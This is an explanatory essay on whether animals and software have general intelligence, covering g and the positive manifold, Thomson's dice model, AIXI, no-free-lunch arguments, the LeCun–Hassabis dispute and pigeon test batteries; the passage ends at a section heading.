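# Whether animals and software have general intelligence, and how to test for it

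## What general intelligence means and what is disputed

General intelligence is the capacity to do well, or learn to do well, at many kinds of task. Its opposite, narrow competence, is skill at a limited set of tasks that does not carry over to others. Psychologists have used the term "general intelligence" since the early twentieth century, mainly to describe how people differ. Computer scientists later adopted it in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), their name for software with general intelligence, which they usually measure against people. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of that name to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as games.

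Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence exists and, if it does, what has it. Some think a mouse or a simple learning program has some, though less than people, while others think only people have it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

Four examples help keep the argument concrete: Deep Blue, the honeybee, the chimpanzee and current language models. Deep Blue is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could not play any other board game, not even checkers, according to *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A honeybee builds comb without instruction. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's. A current language model is a program that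 developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason in steps. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

### Three senses of the term

In its statistical sense, general intelligence is a pattern in the test scores of a population. Individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and a single number for each individual captures much of that tendency. Because the pattern consists of differences between individuals, one chimpanzee cannot show it, and neither can a hive of identical bees, however clever each bee is.

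In the breadth sense, general intelligence concerns how many kinds of task an agent can do now, however it acquired the skill. The answer depends heavily on which tasks are counted. A language model does better than a chimpanzee on any list of written tasks, but worse on a list that includes climbing or cracking nuts. Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

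In the learning sense, general intelligence is the ability to learn to do new things. LessWrong's *General intelligence*, an entry on a discussion site with a long interest in AI, defines it as a capacity to learn a huge variety of domains that instinct does not supply. People build skyscrapers and moon rockets, for example, although none of their ancestors needed to. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise judges intelligence by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition also fits this sense, since he separates intelligence from skill that a developer can produce with enough training data.

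| | Statistical sense | Breadth sense | Learning sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program | No answer for one program, and chess alone gives no range of tests | One task | None outside chess |
| Honeybee | Needs scores from many bees on many tests | A few tasks, largely inherited | Some, such as where to find flowers; how far it extends is an empirical matter |
| Chimpanzee | Needs scores from many chimpanzees on many tests | Many physical and social tasks | Well short of a person's; in dispute whether the gap is one of degree |
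| Language model | Needs scores from many models on many benchmarks | Very wide for written tasks, slight for physical ones | Depends on whether training counts as the model's own learning |

The LessWrong entry treats AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as narrow because it could learn nothing outside Go. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treats it as a step towards generality because a variant of its algorithm later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. These descriptions are compatible because the first is about the finished Go player and the second is about the method that produced it, which could also produce players of other games.

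The same ambiguity about what counts as the learner matters more with a language model. The model has learned a great many kinds of task if we count its whole training process as part of the learner. If the learner is only the finished model, its generality depends on how much it can learn in use, from instructions and examples unlike those in its training. The question hardly arises for a chimpanzee, because the same animal does the learning and takes the test.

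All three senses differ from being very good at something. Capability is how difficult the tasks are that an agent can solve, and generality is how evenly its success is spread over kinds of task. Deep Blue had a great deal of capability but almost no generality. The LessWrong entry says a mind could also be weaker than a human one and still be highly general, and for that reason warns against treating AGI and "human-level AI" as the same thing.

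### The positive manifold and g

The statistical sense has the longest history and the most exact definition. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman published *General Intelligence*, which reported the correlations among six measures of pupils at a preparatory school: their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and how finely they could tell two tones apart. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and telling tones apart, to 0.83, between classics and French. French and English correlated at 0.67, so either predicts about 45% of the variation in the other. The LessWrong entry gives 67% because it leaves out the squaring.

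Psychologists use the term positive manifold for the pattern in which scores on different tests all correlate positively in a population. Krakauer describes the correlations as overwhelmingly positive across sets of tests, populations and cultures. The single statistical factor that summarises a positive manifold among individuals of one species is called g.

One common way to compute g is to take the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their total variance as any one such sum can. Suppose that there are K tests and that every pair correlates at the same value r, which is zero or more. Rescale each test so that its variance is 1, which makes the total variance K. Since no test differs from any other in its correlations, the best weights are equal, and the variance along that component comes to 1 + (K − 1)r: a test's correlation with itself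 plus its correlations with the K − 1 others. The share of variance that the first component explains is therefore

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.25, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.25) / 5, or 40%, of the variance in scores. It would explain 1/5, or 20%, even if the tests were uncorrelated, so half of the 40% is not evidence that the tests have anything in common. The share also depends on the number of tests. With twenty tests and the same correlation, it falls to about 29%, although the people and their abilities haven't changed. For Spearman's six measures, whose correlations average 0.61, it is at least 68%.

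Factor analysis, a related method, excludes the variance unique to each test and counts only what the tests share. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, its single factor explains a share r of the total variance, so the five tests above would yield 25% instead of 40%, and five unrelated tests would yield 0%. This is one reason published percentages for g are hard to compare. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical of the first component in human test batteries. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), puts the usual figure for g at around a third.

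Shalizi mainly objects that people are too impressed by such numbers. Whenever all the correlations are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive weight. He generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, without assuming any underlying ability. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance. A large g therefore confirms that the correlations are positive and fairly strong, which the correlation table already shows.

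### A summary of scores or a cause in the mind

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistic just described, from psychological g, a supposed single mental capacity that makes the scores rise and fall together. In his 1904 paper, Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" but put off the question of what it was. He came to regard g as more than a statistic and linked it to "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

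A factor can summarise measurements well without being their cause. Shalizi runs the same kind of analysis on ten attributes of car models and finds a leading factor that rises with price, weight, horsepower and length, and falls with fuel economy. This factor amounts to the car's size, which is useful to know but is not a component of the car.

Spearman argued for a common cause from a more specific pattern than positive correlations alone. If one factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of how strongly each depends on that factor. Any two columns in the table of correlations must then be proportional to each other. Spearman found roughly this pattern and took it as proof of a common factor.

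Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that the proof failed by replacing mental tests with dice. He defined ten "tests", each the total of a particular set of dice, and let some dice count towards several tests. No die counted towards more than five of the ten, so there was no general factor. Two tests correlate to the extent that they share dice. For example, a test with 20 dice and another with 21, having 5 in common, correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. A general factor should give a value of 1, and the dice gave an average of 1.04. Thomson calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to begin to distinguish his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

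In Thomson's later version, the mind contains a large pool of small processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random portion of them. If five tests each draw on a random quarter of the pool, any two will share on average a quarter of the bonds that each uses. They therefore correlate at 0.25 and the first component explains 40% of the variance, as in the worked example above. A single cause that accounts for a quarter of the variance in each test produces the same correlations. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi accepts that correlations cannot distinguish the two accounts and looks for another property of the data that might.

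Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that a bond which can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has assumed g in small parts instead of explaining it away. This is a fair point against Thomson's later version, in which every bond is available to every test. It is weaker against his 1916 dice model, because no die counted towards more than half of the tests, though Thomson conceded that he had not arranged the dice at random. He also wrote that the right conclusion was that the mathematics had left the question open, not that general ability is a fiction.

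*A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), by van der Maas and colleagues, derives a positive manifold from mental processes that help each other grow during development, with no common cause. The evidence for this model is thin so far. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), Gignac looked for a general factor that strengthens with age in test data from 5,200 people. He found only a weak rise up to about age ten and attributed much or all of it to differences in the number of subtests, though he cautioned that his study had important limitations.

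Which of these accounts is right also matters for animals. If g is one capacity, it makes sense to ask whether a chimpanzee has it, but if g is the overlap among hundreds of small processes, a chimpanzee may have most of them and lack some, so the question has no single answer. The LessWrong entry sets g aside when discussing AI, arguing that the thing to explain is how people differ from chimpanzees, and that variation among people is a poor guide to this. It compares the problem to building the first aircraft, where one should ask how birds stay up at all rather than why some pigeons fly better than others.

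### Degree, kind and the open questions

A difference in degree means having more of an ability that others also have, while a difference in kind means having an ability that others lack. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treats generality as a whole as a matter of degree, since mice can learn a maze, while people learn more complicated things and combine them better. But it also contrasts a driver who memorises separate routes with one who has learned the map, which looks more like a difference in how they learn than in how much. The LessWrong hypothesis about human evolution also includes both, with new mental algorithms as a difference in kind, and improved old algorithms and a bigger brain as differences in degree. So people can differ from chimpanzees in kind in one component and in degree in the rest.

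Differences in kind and differences in degree are harder to tell apart in an experiment than their definitions suggest, because a small difference in degree can cause complete failure on a task, which looks like a difference in kind. For example, an animal that can hold only three items in mind will fail completely at a task that needs four.

Gopnik's denial that general intelligence exists depends partly on how broadly "general" is defined. She argues that different problems need different abilities and that no single type of intelligence can do everything. Those who believe in general intelligence mostly accept this, and point out that people cannot match the best chess programs or break a secure cryptographic code by thought alone. But she also argues that abilities can conflict, which this concession does not address. Young children, for example, plan badly partly because they learn fast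 and flexibly. If such trade-offs are common, there may be no single scale that ranks minds from less to more general, and "more general than a mouse" would be meaningful only for a specified list of tasks.

Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether animals have general intelligence. The disagreement is mostly about the learning sense of the term and about whether people's advantage is one of degree or kind. The second is whether software has it. Few would deny that today's language models can do a broad range of written tasks, so the argument is over whether that breadth comes from a general ability to learn or from a very large store of narrow skills. The third is what test could show that either has it. People normally take a high exam mark as a sign that the candidate can do other things as well. Mitchell told Scientific American that this inference fails for machines, because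 a standardised test cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly.

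## Arguments that general intelligence is simple and already common

Some people think that whether animals and software have general intelligence can be settled without a test, from facts about computation or brains that few dispute. Their arguments appear more often in online discussions than in journals. Others use equally abstract arguments to conclude the opposite, that nothing has general intelligence and people only appear to have it.

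### Universal machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that a single machine of this kind can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. Computer scientists call a system that can do this Turing-complete, which means it can run any program given enough memory and time.

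The argument from this result to generality has three premises:

- A large rewritable memory and a simple controller, suitably combined, make a Turing-complete system.
- A Turing-complete system can run every program, including every program for learning or planning.
- Computers have a memory and a controller of this kind, and so do the brains of people and many other animals.

It follows that computers, people and many animals are already general, and that they differ only in memory, speed and the programs they run.

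Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in eight lines, yet an endless row of these cells, started in the right pattern, can carry out any computation.

No brain or laptop is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite, but a laptop is still a general-purpose computer in practice. However, being able to run every program doesn't make a system generally intelligent. A computer with an empty disk could run a program that plays chess or designs bridges, but it can do neither until someone supplies the program. General intelligence in the learning sense is largely the ability to find the program, and Turing-completeness doesn't provide that ability. Otherwise, a row of Rule 110 cells, which is Turing-complete, would be as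 intelligent as any other system.

What an animal's neurons could compute in principle also differs from what the animal can do on request. A person can read an unfamiliar procedure and follow it, using pencil and paper as extra memory, but nobody knows how to give a rat an arbitrary procedure to follow. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk following a procedure with pencil and paper.

The argument is almost impossible to refute by watching behaviour if it is a claim about hardware, because its supporters can blame any failure on a missing program. It becomes testable only if they also explain why the program is missing. One explanation is that animals lack the knowledge that people pass on to each other.

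### A planning algorithm or accumulated knowledge

*A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, a LessWrong post by Thane Ruthenis (2023), argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, like Turing-completeness. In Ruthenis's view, people have it because they can model any mathematical object and can treat complicated things as simpler ones, such as a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. In the comments, cfoster0 accepted the comparison but thought that other animals had crossed the threshold too. cfoster0 argued that the human advantage comes from language and culture, which let people store and combine what they learn.

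Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is necessary but not enough. A general mind also needs a planning algorithm that can take any new model the mind constructs and work out what to do with it. Ruthenis expects that someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, was told the rules and had an hour to think would easily beat a machine that moves at random. The player would not have to imagine thousands of random games first, because they could work out from the rules that the centre square is a good move. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge on two. An animal, by contrast, learns about a new fruit by eating it, so it acquires the concept of the fruit and the habit of eating or avoiding it at the same time.

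In cfoster0's view, the example tests language as much as planning. An animal cannot be told the rules of a game, so it could not show this ability even if it had it. Planning with learned concepts is also a familiar kind of algorithm, model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its actions change the world and uses that knowledge to plan for reward. cfoster0 thinks other animals do this too.

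A 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik supports cfoster0 on this point. They let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding food. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and by the twelfth these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. They had learned the layout without any reward and used it once they had a reason to. So acting and being rewarded is not the only way animals learn what to do. But rats evolved to find their way around, and the experiment does not show that they could plan with a structure as foreign to them as a board game.

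cfoster0 separated three places where a sharp change between animals and people might lie. One is the architecture of the mind, where the threshold is real but very low. Another is the learning algorithm. Several general-purpose algorithms are known, but none is efficient at everything, and cfoster0 sees no sign that people have a secret one. The last is the content that minds learn, and here the change was enormous but gradual. Ruthenis answered that content cannot pile up without the special algorithm, since a mind that can't plan with new concepts has no use for a language full of them.

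The hardest fact for cfoster0 to explain is that only people built a technological civilisation. If language and culture need nothing beyond what many animals already have, more species should have at least the culture of early humans. Something must have started the process in our ancestors, and one commenter suggested that it was partly their hands, which gave tools, and therefore learning about tools, unusual value.

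Whatever started it may have been small. Another commenter compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series, which fits culture well. If each idea leads on average to r more, one idea yields 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), ideas in total. That is 2 if r is 0.5, 5 if r is 0.8 and 10 if r is 0.9, and the total grows without limit once r reaches 1. A steady rise in an ability that other animals share could therefore produce results that look like a difference in kind.

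When cfoster0 asked what the world would look like without a threshold, Ruthenis predicted more variety among animal minds. An octopus, for example, might regularly succeed by methods that people could not understand even after studying them. In fact, people can usually explain how animals get what they want. But as a commenter pointed out, this may show only that people are cleverer than octopuses. People could explain animals' methods just as well if intelligence came in degrees and people had the most.

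One proposed test for software is to train a system only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it can make the discoveries that came next. Ruthenis doubts that this would settle much. The system might make discoveries from soon after that date by combining two known ideas that no single person happened to know, and if it had to make discoveries from much later, most people would fail too. Another commenter suggested removing one field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and giving the system the problems that led people to invent it. Ruthenis also conceded that animals might have a weak form of general intelligence, which would be hard to tell from a large store of learned skills. This means that most evidence about animals can't count against the theory.

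cfoster0's account makes firmer predictions. If it is right, people who grow up without other people's knowledge should do much less than the rest of us, and an animal that could receive human teaching should do much more than its relatives. It also fits the pace of history better, since people had modern brains for many thousands of years before they had cities. But it still needs some initial difference, and so far neither side has shown whether that difference was one of degree or kind.

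### Universal learners

A different argument starts with learning, so it does not depend on someone supplying the program. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. It predicts the next bit of a string by a weighted vote among all the programs that could have printed the string so far, where a program L bits long has a weight of 2^(−L).

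For example, the string might be 0101010101. A 10-bit program might print 01 forever, while a 15-bit program prints the same ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program would have 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the method would give a 32/33, or 97%, chance that the next digit is 0. The weights have to shrink with length because there are infinitely many programs and the total must be finite. As long as a computable process generates the data, the method's total error stays bounded, however long it runs.

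Marcus Hutter added actions to this scheme and called the resulting agent AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, works out what reward each course of action would bring under each program, and chooses the action with the highest expected total. The definition fits on one line and contains nothing about chess, language or physical objects. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a measure of intelligence:

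Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over all computable environments that give rewards. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has to learn as it goes. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize this measure.

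A universal learner exists in theory, and ordinary computers can run approximations of it. If that is enough for general intelligence, then general intelligence is simple and some software already has it.

The best-known approximation is a program that Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011. It considers only programs that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and it simulates a random sample of possible courses of action rather than examining every one. Without being given any rules in advance, the same program learned tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and several simple mazes and guessing games. It also learned to play a reduced version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the board, though it played well below the best possible level. The program is general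 in the learning sense, but its capability is tiny.

More computing power would not make the original method practical. Even a version that considers only programs up to L bits long has to consider about 2^L of them at every decision. If L is 100, about the number of bits needed to store a twelve-letter word, there are more than 10³⁰ programs. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

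Defenders of AIXI answer that approximation is normal, as when a cook measures half a cup of water without counting molecules. But the cook knows roughly how large the error is. No computable procedure can tell how far an approximation of Solomonoff induction is from the ideal answer, because a short program that explains everything may always turn up later. The success of a practical version therefore depends on its shortcuts, each of which is an assumption about which environments it will operate in.

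The measure is also a weak standard of generality because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no language is the right one. The choice has only a limited effect on pure prediction, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it can almost entirely determine how well an agent that acts performs. An unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly, and an agent's Legg–Hutter score depends heavily on which language the examiner picks. This makes it hard to say how people would score. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong post from 2014, argues that they would do very badly because they'd be hopeless at predicting a random complicated Turing machine. An examiner who had already seen the agents could easily pick a language that favors one of them, because changing the language changes which environments count as simple.

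Unlike a definition, the claim that a simple general method is enough could be false. It predicts that a single short learning program will improve at every kind of task as its computing power and data grow. Language models give this some support. Developers train them by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors, and one commenter on Ruthenis's post thought this procedure already met the post's definition of general intelligence. But the training needs an enormous amount of text written by people, so much of the models' ability again comes from accumulated knowledge.

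### Animals as general but less intelligent

Another argument, also from discussions on LessWrong, separates generality from intelligence much as this account separates generality from capability. Someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but no more general. By the same reasoning, people are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general, and even insects may be highly general, though not very intelligent.

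The argument depends on judging a system's generality by the breadth of the domain it deals with. A chess program deals only with a board and a text-only language model only with text, but an animal deals with the physical world directly and in real time. It predicts what it will sense next, moves accordingly and learns when its prediction is wrong. On this view, nothing could be much more general than an animal already is, because the physical world contains all the other domains.

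The last step doesn't follow, because an animal can live in a world that contains many kinds of problem and still handle only a few of them. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, which shows how little of their surroundings they take into account. A chicken can move, feed and avoid predators, but it would probably do worse at a Rubik's cube than a robot arm turning the faces at random. The LessWrong entry on general intelligence makes the same point by noting that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

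Some supporters of the argument also claim that a mouse's brain has much the same architecture as a person's and is simply smaller, so anyone who could build an artificial mouse could scale it up to human intelligence and beyond. The architectures are similar, but this does not show that size is the only thing missing, since elephants have larger brains than people but have not developed science. A scaled-up mouse would also have no parents who could teach it through language. One proponent has conceded that cultural learning, which lets people adapt without waiting for their genes to change, might count as a step up in generality.

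Two kinds of observation would count against this argument. The first is that animals fail to learn some kind of task even at its easiest level, under conditions that suit their bodies and motives. If they lacked only capability, they would fail at the hard versions but learn the easy ones. The second is that related species with larger brains learn the same kinds of task faster but never learn new kinds. In that case, enlarging a mouse's brain would probably not let it learn new kinds either. Explaining every such failure by saying that the animal is general but not intelligent enough would make the argument unfalsifiable.

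### People as existing general intelligences

*Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, a blog post, counts everyone in the world, then about 7.7 billion people, as a general intelligence, and says most of them would work for less than two dollars an hour. It argues that ten times as many people would not make the world much better off, because tools and materials limit progress more than brains do, and that artificial general intelligences would face the same limits. Bronze Age people could not make steel because they had no way to reach the temperature, mine the iron or organise the trade, and Max Planck would not have discovered quantum physics in the Stone Age.

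This argument assumes that people have general intelligence and is about its value, so it provides no evidence about animals or software. But its examples are relevant to the dispute between Ruthenis and cfoster0. If Planck needed centuries of other people's instruments and mathematics, then people's achievements are a poor measure of how general one person's mind is.

The post's argument about value has a gap. The benefits of extra brains do not grow in proportion to their number, as the post says, but they can still be large. If the rate of discovery grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would still make discoveries about three times as fast. Low wages are also weak evidence, since they reflect what one more worker adds under present conditions, including the worker's education and access to tools. The first person to reply to the post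 also objected that artificial minds might differ from people in speed, cost or ability to work together, and that any of these differences could make them important even if they were no cleverer than a person.

If the argument is right, adding large amounts of cheap mental work while laboratories, materials and instruments stay the same would only lengthen the queue for equipment. Faster discovery under those conditions would be evidence against it.

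### No free lunch

The opposite view is that people are not general either. Its main mathematical support is a group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, which is that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A similar theorem about learning is easy to check in a small case.

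Suppose a hidden rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees two of the labels and has to guess the third. Whatever those two labels are, exactly two rules fit them, and these two rules disagree about the third object. If all eight rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time.

The theorem assumes that all rules are equally likely. Objects described by 20 yes-or-no properties come in 1,048,576 kinds, and there are 2^1,048,576 rules for labelling each kind yes or no. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 of these rules have a description shorter than a million bits, so almost every rule has no description much shorter than a full list of its labels. Nobody could learn such a rule from examples, because the examples contain no information about the remaining cases. Learning works because the environments that people care about contain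 patterns. The theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction and the Legg–Hutter measure, because they give more weight to patterns with short descriptions.

Another limit on learning does not depend on this condition. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program gets every bit wrong, yet the sequence is computable because anyone with a copy of the program can generate it. So no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For this reason, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that no computable mind can do well in all environments, but it calls the theorems uninteresting because a mind that does well in almost all environments would be enough.

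The post also suggests that generality may take too much effort to build. For example, suppose a mind's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. If minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most specialised mind is the most powerful, even though a low score in any area lowers the product. *Orthogonality is expensive* similarly argues that a system can handle recurring patterns with fewer resources by specialising in them, so designers have to trade generality against efficiency. The size of that trade-off depends on facts about minds and tasks that the theorems don't cover.

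However, a commenter on the 2014 post pointed out that people can specialise in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialist. If a general learner that specialises later were a bad design, this ability would need another explanation.

### LeCun against Hassabis

This dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves.

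Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

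Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being universal. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) likewise distinguishes competence at every possible task from the capacity to become competent in new domains. The LessWrong entry calls it a fallacy to dismiss how much more people can learn than chimpanzees on the grounds that nothing is perfectly general. But Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the same flaw as the argument from universal machines, because it assumes that a system able to run any program can learn anything. Taken literally, it also conflicts with the example of a sequence constructed to defeat its own predictor. His view of current software implies that being an approximate Turing machine is not enough for general intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he considered today's AI systems "nowhere near" AGI, a month after he had classed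 them with brains as approximate Turing machines.

LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true of every possible learner, so it doesn't help compare people with chimpanzees or software. They also argue that a system with finite energy cannot serve infinitely many tasks, since each would get almost none. This assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but learning to count, for example, takes effort once and then helps with cooking, trade and astronomy.

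Their most concrete evidence is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. They say he is good only by human standards, since a modern programmer can write a much stronger chess program without much difficulty. This is a good argument about capability but a weaker one about learning, because AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, played about 44 million practice games, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

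LeCun's denial is also narrower than it sounds. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he judges intelligence by how someone handles a new problem without prior training, which is close to the learning sense. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn many things, and they want AI researchers to aim for adaptability. But they won't call human adaptability general because they say it extends only to the kinds of task that people evolved to address.

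Evidence could test this part of their view, but only if the tasks that people evolved for are defined in a way that does not change with the results. Early humans did not do quantum physics or write software. If these count as tasks that people evolved for because they use abilities such as spatial reasoning, then almost anything people learn will count. If they don't count, people have already learned a good deal outside the range. The claim would be stronger if its supporters could name, in advance, a kind of problem that a modest program can learn from examples but that people cannot learn from the same examples, even with pencil, paper and plenty of time. The problem would also need to have a simple underlying pattern.

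### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Another group of critics rejects the question in its usual form. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, holds that AGI is undefinable, because a system that can do everything makes sense only once someone says what "everything" includes. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns a similar complaint into mathematics. A claim that an agent is general, on this account, has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of computing, memory, time and practice. The agent's generality is then its expected score:

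G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here τ is a task drawn at random according to the stated frequencies, A is the agent, B is the budget and Π is the score. Majumdar argues that without those details, the statement that something has general intelligence is undefined rather than false. The Legg–Hutter measure fits this form, with all computable environments included, weights based on the length of their programs and no limit on the budget.

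Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can turn a general agent into one that no longer qualifies. How serious this is depends on what "small" means. Suppose an agent must succeed on 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on exactly 95%. Moving 0.1% of the weight from tasks it can do to tasks it can't will disqualify it, but its success rate only falls to 94.9%. Moving weight between tasks can never lower an average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than the weight moved. The score can fall further when every task changes a little, for example when an examiner rewords all the questions. An agent that had learned the wording could then fail every question, which would be good evidence that its competence was narrow.

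He also argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is general. The same is true of whether a program will ever stop, but programmers still learn a great deal by testing programs. Similarly, testing an agent on a sample of tasks can show that it probably meets a stated standard, but can't prove that it does.

A claim that something is "more general than a mouse" must specify a list of tasks, as with Gopnik's trade-offs. On Majumdar's definition, it must also specify how much practice is allowed, since an animal that fails a task after ten attempts might learn it after a thousand.

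## Correlations between test scores in animals

Researchers look for g in an animal species by giving many individuals the same set of tests, called a battery, and checking whether those that do well on one test also do well on the others. They have done this with mice, monkeys, chimpanzees, dogs, several kinds of bird and a few kinds of fish. Strictly, a battery tests only for general intelligence in the statistical sense, but most researchers who run one hope to find out something about the learning sense too.

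### How a battery works

Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, gave 22 pigeons four touchscreen tasks, with grain as the reward. Not every bird did every task.

- **Picture pairs (associative learning).** The bird saw a picture of a food or an animal and had to peck the picture that the experimenters had arbitrarily paired with it. There were four pairs. The score was the number of daily sessions a bird needed to reach 80% correct on all four, which ranged from 8 to the maximum of 35.
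- **Reversals (flexibility).** The bird chose between a blue and a yellow circle, only one of which paid. Once it was 90% correct in two sessions running, the experimenters swapped the colours, and they did this five times. The score came from the first session after the fourth and fifth swaps, because scores after the first two swaps did not correlate with the later ones.
- **Delayed matching (memory).** The bird saw a red or green circle, waited up to eight seconds and picked the circle that matched. This task gave two scores, one for how well the bird told the circles apart without a delay and one for how quickly its memory faded.
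- **Reaction time.** The bird pecked whichever of eight circles lit up, and the experimenters took its median time.

The tasks took an average of 84 days per bird, not counting preliminary training. Flaim and Blaisdell then reversed the scales on which lower scores were better, ranked the birds on each measure and correlated the ranks.

They expected all the correlations to be positive, but with scores from the middle of training, three of the ten were negative, including the strongest, which was −0.49 between reaction time and the first memory score. The principal component analysis produced two components, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance. The memory and reversal scores dominated one, and reaction time and picture pairs dominated the other. Age explains part of this split. The birds were between 1 and 18 years old, and the older ones were slower and needed more sessions to learn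 the picture pairs.

Flaim and Blaisdell also ran the analysis without reaction time, because they could not separate the time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move. Human studies can separate the two, and only decision time is consistently related to g. Without reaction time, every measure had a positive weight on the first component, which explained 44% of the variance. But a second component remained, and it accounted for most of the variation in picture-pair learning. They concluded that pigeons have something similar to g, but said their sample was too small for robust statistics.

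The pigeon result is not much better than chance would produce in such a small sample. Each correlation rests on about 17 birds, and in a sample of that size two unrelated tests typically correlate at about ±0.25 by chance (1/√16). Principal component analysis chooses the weights that explain the most variance, so chance correlations inflate the first component's share. With 17 birds and four unrelated measures, the first component would explain roughly 40% of the variance on average, close to the 44% found in the pigeons, whereas in a very large sample it would explain about 25%. The weights would all have the same sign one time in eight, since two of the sixteen possible sign patterns are all positive or all negative. Two of the four measures also came from the same memory task, so the analysis covered only three tasks.

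### Results in other species

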